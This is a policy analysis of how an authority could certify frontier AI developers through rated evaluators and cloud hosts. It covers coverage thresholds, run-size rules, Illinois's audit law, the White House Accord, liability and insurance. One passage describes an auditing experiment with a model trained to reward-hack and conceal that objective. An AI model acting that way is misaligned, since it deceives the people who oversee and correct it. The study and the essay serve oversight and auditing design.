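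Cloud hosts are easier to rate, at least for bookkeeping. A host generates thousands of records of chip use, and an authority could compare a random sample with meter readings or customers' own logs. If it checked 300 records and found no errors, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was no more than about 1 per cent. The check might take weeks. The result would support a grade for how accurately the host reports computing power, but it would reveal very little about how the host behaves in the rare case when its largest customer asks it to hide something.

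### Seeded faults, repeat audits and peer review

An authority could test evaluators on problems with known answers instead of relying on their track records. For example, it could plant a fault in a model or in a set of company records and see whether the evaluator finds it. Laboratories already take proficiency tests like this, analysing samples whose contents the organiser knows.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that the method can work for AI. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system that rewards models during training, and to conceal this. They then gave the model to four teams that did not know its hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only ask the model questions, failed.

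The teams tested only one model, and they knew that something was wrong with it. Still, the fourth team's failure matters for rating design because it may reflect the team's limited access more than its skill. A rating body would therefore need to give all evaluators the same access or publish separate scores for each level of access. An evaluator that scored high with full access would not deserve the same confidence when a developer let it see only a finished model.

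Seeded faults produce evidence quickly. If an evaluator found 18 out of 20, its estimated detection rate would be 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 68 to 99 per cent. That range is wide, but narrow enough to distinguish a good evaluator from one that finds only half. The authority could repeat the exercise every year with new faults.

Planted faults have to resemble real ones, but the authority can only plant problems it has thought of, and evaluators might learn to recognise its style. Planted faults also test competence more than honesty. An evaluator that knows it is being tested has every reason to report what it finds, but with a real client it may be tempted to stay silent. To test honesty, the authority would have to hide a fault in an ordinary assessment with the developer's cooperation and check whether the evaluator reported it, perhaps after pressure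 from the developer to stay silent. This test would be realistic but awkward, because the authority would be asking a developer to deceive the organisation that inspects it.

Repeat audits avoid artificial faults by having two evaluators examine the same model independently. The authority can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how much both have missed, with a method that ecologists use to count animals they cannot all catch:

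estimated total faults = (faults A found × faults B found) ÷ faults both found

Suppose evaluator A finds 12 faults and evaluator B finds 10, including six that A also found. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20 faults. Together they found 16, so about four remain undiscovered. A found six of B's 10, which suggests that A detects around 60 per cent of faults, while B found six of A's 12, which suggests around 50 per cent.

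The calculation assumes that the evaluators search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, both would probably find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, especially if they used the same public benchmarks. Their findings would overlap too much, which would make the estimate of missed faults too low. In the extreme case, two evaluators that missed the same faults would agree completely and both appear excellent. An authority should therefore pair evaluators that use different methods, for instance one that questions the model and one that analyses its internal workings.

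Peer review is cheaper because an experienced evaluator only has to read another's working papers and judge whether the work supports the conclusions. Reviewers can detect sloppy reasoning, undisclosed limitations and tests that nobody could reproduce. But peer review has a bad precedent in accounting. American accounting firms used to review one another, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the time that Enron, an Andersen client, collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board the following year, and the board's own staff took over the inspections.

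AI evaluators would find it even harder to criticise one another, because the field is small and a harsh reviewer might soon need the other firm's cooperation. Peer review could still help evaluators improve their methods if they shared the results privately, but a public rating should give peer reviews little weight unless the reviewers came from outside the group.

Seeded faults seem to be the best proxy for an evaluator's testing skill, and repeat audits the best way to check its work on real models. Neither can justify a single letter grade for the evaluator's overall quality. An authority could instead publish each result separately. For example, it could report that an evaluator with full access found 18 of 20 seeded faults, that a second team confirmed most of its findings on one client's model, and that its four clients had no serious incidents in two years, though four clients are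 too few for that to mean much. Buyers would have more to read than a single grade, but they would know which parts of the evaluator's reputation had been tested.

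## How much of a developer's activity must be covered

A well-rated intermediary can vouch only for the work that passes through it. The case for delegated certification therefore has a fourth premise, that rated intermediaries cover enough of a developer's activity. A rule would probably define "enough" as a percentage, but a frontier developer uses so much computing power that even a small uncovered percentage may be sufficient to train a dangerous model.

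### Four thresholds a scheme could set

An authority could set a minimum coverage share for the developer. It could also set three thresholds to decide whether an intermediary's work counts towards any developer's coverage. The figures in the table are only examples.

| Threshold | What it tests | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the developer | How much of its activity passes through rated intermediaries | At least 90% |
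| Size or experience of the intermediary | Whether it has done enough of this work to be competent | At least 20 model assessments |
| Compliance among its clients | Whether it tolerates clients that break the rules | At least 95% comply |
| Dependence on one client | Whether it can afford to report bad news | At most 15% of income |

The thresholds affect one another. Suppose a developer does 60 per cent of its training with host A, 35 per cent with host B and the rest in its own data centre, giving it 95 per cent coverage. If host B loses its rating because its other clients broke the rules, the developer's coverage immediately falls to 60 per cent, although the developer has changed nothing. An authority would therefore need to give developers time to move their work. The income limit could also disqualify good evaluators in a small market, since an evaluator with four equal clients gets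 25 per cent of its income from each.

### Share caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The closest precedent for a coverage threshold is geographic. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a company based in the United States or one of 18 allies and partners could apply for a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2025) set three limits on where an approved company could put its advanced chips:

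- no more than 25 per cent of its computing power outside the United States and the 18 others
- no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group
- for American companies, no more than 50 per cent outside the United States

BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set the first limit as a minimum, requiring companies to keep at least 75 per cent of their chips in the trusted group. An American company with a million identical chips could have put up to 500,000 abroad, with at most 250,000 outside the group and at most 70,000 in, say, Malaysia.

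The rule's percentages were shares of the combined total processing performance (TPP) of all the advanced chips that the company, its subsidiaries and its parents owned. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required the company to send BIS a chip count for each facility every February and August. An accredited assessor had to attest to each company's security every year, but not to its chip count. The company itself would have supplied the total, although BIS could audit its records and buildings.

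This definition has two gaps that a coverage rule for AI developers should avoid. It counts only chips a company owns, so a developer that rented all its chips would have a total of zero. It also counts chips by location regardless of how much they are used, so an idle chip in Texas would offset a busy one in Malaysia.

BIS used absolute quotas for approved companies from outside the trusted group. Each could install 633 million TPP in a country in early 2025, equal to about 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with the quota rising to about 320,000 H100s in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep the companies' clusters about 12 months behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. A share cap cannot do this, because it rises as the company grows. Under the 7 per cent limit, an approved company with five million H100s could have put 350,000 of them in one country, more than the 2027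 quota.

BIS never enforced the rule before abolishing it in November 2026, so nobody learned whether the caps worked. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, found that the rule was still legally in effect that May. The caps are therefore a useful example of how to write a share threshold, but they provide no evidence that companies would report their totals accurately.

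### A minimum fleet and a maximum fraud rate

The European Union once set a minimum size for the classification societies that inspect ships for governments. A 1994 directive required a society to have at least 1,000 ocean-going ships in its class, totalling at least 5 million tons, and at least 100 surveyors who worked only for it. Such a minimum makes sense because a society that has surveyed 1,000 ships has probably seen most kinds of defect.

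However, size is a crude test of quality. The American Bureau of Shipping, one of the world's largest societies, had classed the *Prestige*, a tanker that broke up off Spain in 2002 and caused a huge oil spill. One accident doesn't prove a society is careless, but it shows that a large fleet doesn't guarantee quality. The minimum also kept out skilled newcomers. The directive partly dealt with this by allowing three-year recognition for societies that met all the requirements except those on size, but only in countries that requested it. A 2009 regulation dropped the fixed minimum and instead required staff and resources in proportion to the fleet.

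An AI authority would have even more reason to avoid a high minimum, because only a few evaluators have assessed several frontier models. It could give a new evaluator provisional status and count its work towards coverage only if an experienced evaluator had repeated part of it.

Card payments offer a precedent for judging an intermediary by its clients' conduct. A merchant's bank signs up shops and websites and passes their payments to a network such as Visa. Under a monitoring programme that Visa introduced in April 2025, it calculates a monthly ratio for each of these banks:

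ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

The ratio covers payments made without presenting a card, such as online purchases. In most regions at the start of 2026, Visa classed a bank as "above standard" at 0.5 per cent and "excessive" at 0.7 per cent, and could charge it fees.

This is a limit on bad payments, not a minimum share of honest merchants, so a bank can meet it even if one of its merchants has a high rate of bad payments. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a month, of which 4,000 lead to fraud reports or disputes. Its ratio is 0.4 per cent, which is within the limit. But one merchant with 50,000 payments might account for 2,000 of the bad ones, a rate of 4 per cent. Visa therefore also monitors large merchants individually.

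The same problem would be worse for a cloud host. Suppose a host has 20 clients, and 19 small start-ups comply but one frontier developer doesn't. Then 95 per cent of its clients comply, but if the frontier developer uses 80 per cent of the host's chips, compliant clients account for only 20 per cent of the computing. An authority should use the share of computing, or judge the largest clients separately.

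Like the grading of ship inspectors, Visa's method relies on outside evidence. Reports of fraud come mainly from cardholders' banks, so a merchant's bank can't improve its ratio by not reporting fraud.

### What counts as activity

The formula for coverage is simple:

coverage share = covered activity ÷ total activity

The result depends heavily on what "activity" means. The next table describes an invented developer in a single year.

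| Measure | Covered activity and total | Coverage share | Who could check the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1.8 × 10^27 of 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 90% | Hosts, chip suppliers and power companies, each in part |
| Spending on development | $3.5 billion of $5 billion | 70% | Financial auditors |
| Models trained | 4 of 8 | 50% | An embedded evaluator with wide access |
| Users | 297 million of 300 million | 99% | Mostly the developer itself |

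The developer would pass a 90 per cent rule based on computation or users but fail one based on spending or models, so it would have a strong interest in which measure the authority chose.

Computation is the natural measure for a cloud host, but the authority would have to decide which computation to include. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments and other work, not the final training runs of released models. If "activity" meant only those final runs, a developer could claim full coverage while most of its research was not covered.

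Counting too much activity would be just as misleading. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that BIS's November 2026 rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social networks use. A certifier should exclude them too. Suppose a social network uses 10^28 FLOP at a rated host to choose posts and advertisements, and 10^27 FLOP in its own building to train a frontier model. Its coverage would be 91 per cent if the certifier counted the recommender system, and zero otherwise.

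Spending has the advantage that accountants already audit it, but the total depends on whether it includes salaries and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP of training cost roughly $7 million, well below the European Commission's figure. The price also falls over time. At the rate Erben and colleagues give, the same money buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year, so a $140 million run would cost about $77 million two years later.

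This matters for rules that combine the two measures, such as California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, the final bill applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. The run whose price fell to $77 million would have dropped out of the bill's scope, even though the resulting model would have been just as capable.

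Counting models works better for evaluators, who usually assess one model at a time. But developers now update their models so often that, as Erben and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one. The invented developer could have an evaluator assess eight minor variants of one small model and raise its coverage from 4 of 8 to 12 of 16, or 75 per cent, while still withholding the other four models.

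The number of users is the weakest measure for this purpose, because an unreleased model has no customers even though employees may already be using it to write software or run agents. Counting users may still help with risks that grow with a product's popularity, such as addiction.

An authority that relies on both hosts and evaluators would also need to know how far their coverage overlaps. If rated hosts cover 90 per cent of a developer's computation and rated evaluators examine the models behind 80 per cent of that computation, both cover between 70 and 80 per cent. The rest may have a rated host and no rated evaluator, or the reverse. Publishing the 90 per cent figure alone would overstate the scrutiny the developer had received.

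### Who knows the total

Intermediaries can supply the amount of covered activity from their own records, but calculating the total requires knowing about activity they did not see. A modest error in the total can mean a large error in the unseen part. Suppose a developer reports 2 × 10^27 FLOP, of which rated hosts confirm 1.8 × 10^27, but its true total is 2.4 × 10^27. The true total is 20 per cent higher than reported, but the unseen part is 6 × 10^26, three times the 2 × 10^26 implied by its report, and coverage is 75 per cent instead of 90.

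The usual margins of error in compute accounting could hide such a gap, so an authority would need other evidence. Besides a database of large clusters, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring chip sellers to disclose large sales and, as a last resort, using satellite images. They also describe estimating training compute from a model's test scores. If a model performs far better than its declared training would predict, the developer may have left something out. Or it may have found a more efficient method or trained the model on another model's answers, so a high score would be grounds for questioning the developer but not for accusing it.

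Some of this information may become easier to obtain. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. An authority could compare those figures with what developers declared if it could tell which customer had used the power.

Whether a developer rents or owns its machines affects how hard its total computation is to check. Leading developers don't appear to publish how much of their computation runs on rented machines and how much on their own. Their announcements give a rough picture, but most of the figures in the table are from 2024 and 2025, and capacity has been growing quickly.

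| Developer | Public information | Likely coverage by separate hosts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reported capacity of 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, mostly from partners such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | High |
| Anthropic | Agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million Google chips; announced $50 billion of data centres with Fluidstack a month later | High, but could fall |
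| Meta | Announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s in 2024; signed a contract worth up to $14.2 billion with CoreWeave in 2025 | Partial |
| xAI | Built its own site in Memphis; reportedly arranged to lease some chips from an investment vehicle | Low |
| Google | Designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres | Very low |

These figures are in gigawatts, which measure a site's power supply and do not translate directly into FLOP, so the number of chips is more useful. At 10^15 operations a second each and 40 per cent utilisation, 350,000 H100s would perform about 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, more than twice the invented developer's total.

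A rule that counted only separate hosts would be easy for OpenAI to meet and almost impossible for Google, whatever either company did about safety. A fairer rule would let companies that own their data centres earn coverage another way, for instance by having an independent inspector install meters and read the records there.

Even "owned" and "rented" can be misleading. At OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, one company developed the buildings, Oracle supplies the computing and OpenAI uses it. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the owner of the chips was responsible for applying for approval, and if another company operated them, both companies needed approval. A coverage rule could similarly count computation as covered only if every company with control over the machines had a rating.

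### What fits in the missing tenth

Suppose an authority has solved these problems and knows for certain that a developer used 2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, about as much as 160,000 H100s could perform. Rated intermediaries covered 90 per cent of it. The remainder is:

2 × 10^27 × (1 − 0.9) = 2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is twice California's threshold for a frontier model and 20 times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The developer could have trained a model above both thresholds without any rated intermediary seeing the run.

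The coverage needed to rule this out rises with the developer's size:

minimum coverage share = 1 − (largest acceptable unseen amount ÷ total activity)

| Developer's yearly total | Unseen at 90% coverage | Coverage needed to leave at most 10^26 FLOP | Coverage needed to leave at most 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 | 95% | 99.5% |
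| 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 | 99.5% | 99.95% |

A fixed percentage therefore lets larger developers leave more activity uncovered in absolute terms. An authority could raise the percentage for large developers, but it could not verify 99.5 per cent coverage when the figure for a developer's total activity might be wrong by far more than half a per cent.

A yearly percentage also lets the developer choose when to use unrated machines. If the developer with 2 × 10^27 FLOP spread its work evenly over the year, it could use rated hosts for 11 months and unrated machines for all of December. Its coverage would be nearly 92 per cent, with about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP left uncovered. An authority that calculated the share in January would find that the developer had followed the rule, and a model trained in December might already be in use.

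### When the unsafe work moves

The damage from incomplete coverage depends on which work the intermediaries don't see. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 developers are unsafe and 800 are safe. Suppose also that when intermediaries see all of a developer's work, their checks catch 70 per cent of the unsafe developers and wrongly fail 5 per cent of the safe ones. Then 60 unsafe developers and 760 safe ones receive certificates, so the chance that a certified developer is unsafe is 60 ÷ 820, or 7.3 per cent.

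If coverage is 90 per cent and each unsafe developer's dangerous work is equally likely to be anywhere in its activity, the intermediaries have a 10 per cent chance of never seeing that work. They therefore catch 63 per cent of unsafe developers instead of 70 per cent, and 74 of the 200 pass. If they still fail 5 per cent of safe developers, the chance that a certified developer is unsafe is 74 ÷ 834, or 8.9 per cent, which is only slightly higher than the 7.3 per cent under full coverage.

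The result is very different if unsafe developers choose what to leave out. If each moves its dangerous work to the uncovered 10 per cent and shows the intermediaries only its careful work, all 200 pass. The chance that a certified developer is unsafe becomes 200 ÷ 960, or 20.8 per cent. This is slightly worse than the 20 per cent chance for a developer picked at random, because the checks have rejected 40 safe developers and no unsafe ones. (If the checks also wrongly failed 5 per cent of the unsafe developers' careful work, the figure would be exactly 20 per cent, and the certificate would tell a buyer nothing.)

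The general formula is:

chance that a certified developer is unsafe = u(1 − cd) ÷ (u(1 − cd) + (1 − u)(1 − f))

Here u is the proportion of developers that are unsafe, c is the chance that the dangerous work is in the covered part, d is the chance that the checks detect it there, and f is the proportion of safe developers that the checks wrongly fail.

| Situation | Chance that a certified developer is unsafe |
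|---|---|
| Full coverage | 7.3% |
| 90% coverage, dangerous work anywhere | 8.9% |
| 70% coverage, dangerous work anywhere | 11.8% |
| 50% coverage, dangerous work anywhere | 14.6% |
| 90% coverage, half of unsafe developers move the work | 15.3% |
| 90% coverage, all unsafe developers move the work | 20.8% |

In this example, 50 per cent coverage with no deliberate avoidance is better than 90 per cent coverage when half of unsafe developers avoid it. Raising the requirement from 90 to 95 per cent would not help if the dangerous work still fitted in the remaining 5 per cent. An authority would do better to make it risky to hide dangerous work in the uncovered part. If it inspected the uncovered work of a randomly chosen half of developers, and the inspections also caught 70 per cent of the problems, the last figure in the table would fall from 20.8 to 14.6 per cent.

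Companies tend to keep their most secret projects, which are often their most advanced, on the machines they control most closely. If a coverage rule leaves out those machines, it could miss the riskiest work even when nobody intended to evade the rule.

### Covering every large run

An authority could instead require coverage of every training run above a set size. The developer's total would then matter much less. A run-size rule might work like this:

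1. The authority sets a size, such as 10^26 FLOP.
2. Before a run that will exceed it, the developer notifies the authority and names a rated host and evaluator.
3. The host confirms the planned number of chips and the length of the run, and later reports how much computation the run used.
4. The evaluator examines the model during training and before the developer puts it to use.

The second step could come when the developer commits resources to the main training run, usually between a few days and two weeks before it starts. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify at this point under the EU AI Act. By then, the developer has tested its plans on smaller models and can estimate the total with confidence, but has not yet spent most of the money. A share rule has no equivalent moment, because nobody knows the yearly percentage until the year is over.

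The two rules treat developers of different sizes very differently.

| Developer's yearly total | Rule requiring 90% coverage | Rule covering every run above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Must cover 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP | No duty |
| 2 × 10^27 FLOP | May leave out a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Must cover every run above the limit |
| 2 × 10^28 FLOP | May leave out ten such runs | Must cover every run above the limit |

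The run-size rule is also easier to police. The authority needs only reasonable confidence that the developer has no hidden cluster big enough for a large run, not a precise total. Performing 10^26 FLOP in six months takes about 16,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. A site that size needs a substantial power supply and leaves sales records, so it would be much harder to hide than a discrepancy in the accounts.

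The authority would have to set its reporting limit for clusters low enough to cover those that could train a regulated model. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at the speed assumed here. A developer with 16,000 H100s could have trained a model above California's threshold in half a year without having to report the cluster.

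A developer could avoid a run-size rule by doing many smaller runs, such as 20 runs of 9 × 10^25 FLOP each. This is harmless if the runs are separate experiments, but not if each continues training the same model. The authority would therefore have to add up all the training that contributed to a model, wherever it happened.

Export rules offer two ways to add up computing power across suppliers or sites. The AI Diffusion Rule let a foreign buyer receive chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit applied to shipments from all exporters combined, and the buyer had to certify before each shipment that it would not exceed it. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS's November 2026 rule counts computing power across "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads, and includes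 access through an intermediary. For AI training, a certification like the buyer's would require a developer to declare a model's earlier training to each new host, and a linked-site test would catch a single run spread over several buildings.

Later modifications are harder to deal with. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, approved companies could fine-tune the most advanced closed models outside the trusted group of countries, using up to 25 per cent of the original training operations. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, that would allow 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train a frontier model from scratch. An absolute limit would prevent this, but fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals may need so little computation that no practical limit would catch it. An evaluator would therefore have to check the version the developer actually uses.

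Some developers may also move towards continuous training, in which they keep updating a model with no clear start or end. Erben and colleagues suggest that notification could then be due when a developer commits to a programme it expects to exceed the threshold within a defined period. The host could report each time total training compute passed another 10^26 FLOP, and the evaluator could examine the model then.

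The size limit would also need regular revision. Erben and colleagues consider setting it automatically at a tenth of the largest known run, but warn that leading developers might then disclose information strategically to influence the limit. They favour continuous assessment by a specialist body. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using any such threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, because more efficient methods may produce dangerous models with much less computation.

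The strongest arrangement would probably require coverage of every large run and set a fixed limit on the total computation left uncovered. For example, a developer might have to cover every run above 10^26 FLOP and leave no more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP uncovered each year. For the developer using 2 × 10^27 FLOP, this limit amounts to 97.5 per cent coverage. The authority could not confirm that figure exactly, but it could search for unexplained clusters and inspect a random sample of the uncovered work. The certificate would then state the largest amount of computation that might have gone unchecked, which would be more informative to a buyer than a percentage.

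## What a certificate brings and what happens when it is withdrawn

To be certified, a developer has to spend money and staff time and give up some secrecy, particularly if rated intermediaries have to see every large training run. The fifth premise in the case for delegated certification is that the certificate has consequences that justify these burdens. In early December 2026, that premise was mostly untrue of AI. Illinois had passed a law that will require the largest developers to hire auditors, but neither Illinois nor California made a developer's right to release a model depend on the result.

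### Permission, protection, premiums and trust

A certificate has the most force when a company cannot operate without it, as with a new type of airliner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar for frontier models in a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He wrote that a release should be "blocked or reversed" if the model did not meet high safety standards. The developer would then lose all the revenue from that model, which is a strong incentive to meet the standards but would also put the authority under great pressure to let the model pass.

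The other rewards are weaker. A certificate could reduce a developer's insurance premiums, or what it pays if someone sues it after an accident. Customers might also prefer a certified developer. A large buyer's preference can be almost as powerful as a legal rule. If government departments buy only certified models, for example, a developer without a certificate loses that whole market.

| Reward | What the developer gains | Position in early December 2026 |
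|---|---|---|
| Legal permission | It may train or release a model | Proposed. The European Commission can order a model's withdrawal, but this power does not depend on a certificate |
| Protection from liability | Courts treat it more favourably after an accident | In the 2025 drafts of California's SB 813, but no longer in the bill by January 2026 |
| Cheaper insurance | Lower premiums or more cover | Up to individual insurers |
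| Customers' trust | More sales | The main reward under California's voluntary scheme and the White House Accord |

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law uses the same size thresholds as California's SB 53. The yearly audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

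The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has sound rules on independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) regards such state laws as an emerging national standard for transparency, so these reports may matter to buyers outside Illinois.

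But the audit mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, its written plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover but lets the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards, so an auditor could report that a developer had fully complied with a weak framework.

An unfavourable audit would not stop a developer from releasing a model. The Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or skips the audit, with penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit rule applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company just over that threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. The Act does not let members of the public sue, although they keep their rights under other laws.

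Illinois officials may also see less than the auditor did, because the Act entitles them to the report "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted reports they hold from public-records requests. This suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some, but the clause does not require developers to provide them.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal consequences. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

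National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it, and does not define an independent auditor or require companies to publish audits. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also does not specify a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves.

OpenAI engaged its four evaluators in November partly to comply with the Accord. But a company that dropped its evaluator would risk only embarrassment, and perhaps not even that if it had never published the evaluator's reports. The signatories left open the possibility of turning these commitments into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new federal task force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the next indication of federal policy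 may come around February 2027.

### The liability clause that California dropped

California considered a much more valuable reward. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given companies a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage if a state-designated body had certified the AI model when the harm occurred. The defence would not have covered intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains how this protection from lawsuits could have made people less safe. In its example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family can sue neither the company nor the developer, and the certifier risks only losing its state designation. Companies might also avoid looking for problems, because knowing about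 them could help a victim prove intent.

The bill's author agreed to weaken the clause. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but an injured person could have rebutted this with evidence. The weaker clause also no longer protected companies that only used the model. A committee held back this version of the bill in May 2025, according to Plural Policy.

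The clause was gone when the Senate took up the bill again in January 2026. The Senate's analysis of the new version, which GovBuddy carries, gives no reason. Opposition from consumer groups seems the most likely one. Lawyers representing consumers had argued that courts could already consider a certificate when deciding whether a developer had been careful, so special protection would mainly matter if the certifier's standards were poor. Cost may also have contributed, since the committee that reviewed the bill's finances expected the presumption to make some trials more complex.

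TechNet, an industry group, then complained that the bill lacked clear incentives. The complaint was fair, but protection from lawsuits is a risky solution while nobody can reliably tell good certifiers from bad ones.

### What an insurer could offer

An insurer loses money if it trusts a worthless certificate. Faulty wiring led to claims, so in the 1890s American fire insurers helped pay for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment. An AI insurer could likewise require an evaluation before covering a developer, charge less after a good result, and raise the premium if the evaluator later found a problem.

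The amount a developer could save is roughly:

yearly saving = reduction in the chance of a claim × amount the insurer would pay

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. If certification reduced the yearly chance of a $300 million claim from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the insurer could cut the premium by about $3 million. That saving might pay for a modest evaluation, but it would hardly influence a company that spends billions on computing. Cover of $300 million is also less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that Illinois uses as one test for catastrophic risk.

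Insurers have seen too few claims against frontier developers to know whether a certificate halves the risk. Some would rather not cover that risk at all, and since January 2026 standard wording for US business policies has included an optional exclusion for generative AI.

Cheaper insurance is a more realistic reward for the many smaller companies that build products on these models, because insurers can learn from a large number of moderate claims. This reward works only if companies are liable for the harm they cause, and under SB 813's original defence, a certified developer would have had much less to insure against.

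### When untrustworthy companies want the badge most

A voluntary certificate may appeal most to companies that have trouble earning trust in other ways. Economists call this adverse selection. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found it among the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors.

Edelman checked which of about half a million popular websites had a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer. His data on how the sites behaved came from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its automated systems signed up to each site with a unique email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's programs on a test computer to look for spyware. He repeated the comparison for a rival seal from BBBOnLine.

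| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The pattern remained when Edelman accounted for each site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail the tests.

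A seal should increase a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this test, because 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy sites.

TRUSTe relied heavily on sites' own statements and charged the sites up to $7,999 a year. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require any change from a member. The share of its members that were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure also seems to have risen, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. This comparison assumes that sites' behaviour had not changed, because Edelman had no data on how they behaved in earlier years.

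TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It had a point, because its privacy seal did not forbid spyware or limit how much email a site could send, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But visitors who saw the seal probably took it as a sign of good conduct generally, and AI customers could make the same mistake with a certificate that covers only one kind of risk.

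BBBOnLine examined applicants more thoroughly, and its members did better, but only three of them were untrustworthy, so the difference was not statistically significant. The programme was slow, attracted few members, and later closed to new applicants.

A voluntary AI certificate would repeat TRUSTe's experience if careless developers were keener to apply and the checks let too many of them through. The certificate is a good sign only if:

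careless developers' application rate × pass rate < careful developers' application rate × pass rate

Suppose 80 per cent of careless developers apply, but only 30 per cent of careful ones do, because most careful developers already have a good reputation. If 95 per cent of the careful applicants pass, then 28.5 per cent of all careful developers get a certificate. Unless the checks reject at least about 64 per cent of careless applicants, a larger share of careless developers than careful ones will be certified, and holding a certificate will be a bad sign.

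Nothing suggests that the 2026 pilots attracted the least careful developers. The risk of such adverse selection would be greater if dozens of little-known companies could buy certificates from whichever evaluator was most lenient. Illinois avoids this problem among large developers by requiring all of them to have an audit, but they can still choose a lenient auditor.

### Who pays when a certifier is wrong

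A certifier might be more careful if it had to compensate people for its mistakes. European courts have considered such liability in cases about breast implants. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, as European law required. When French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants. Because PIP went bankrupt, many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland.

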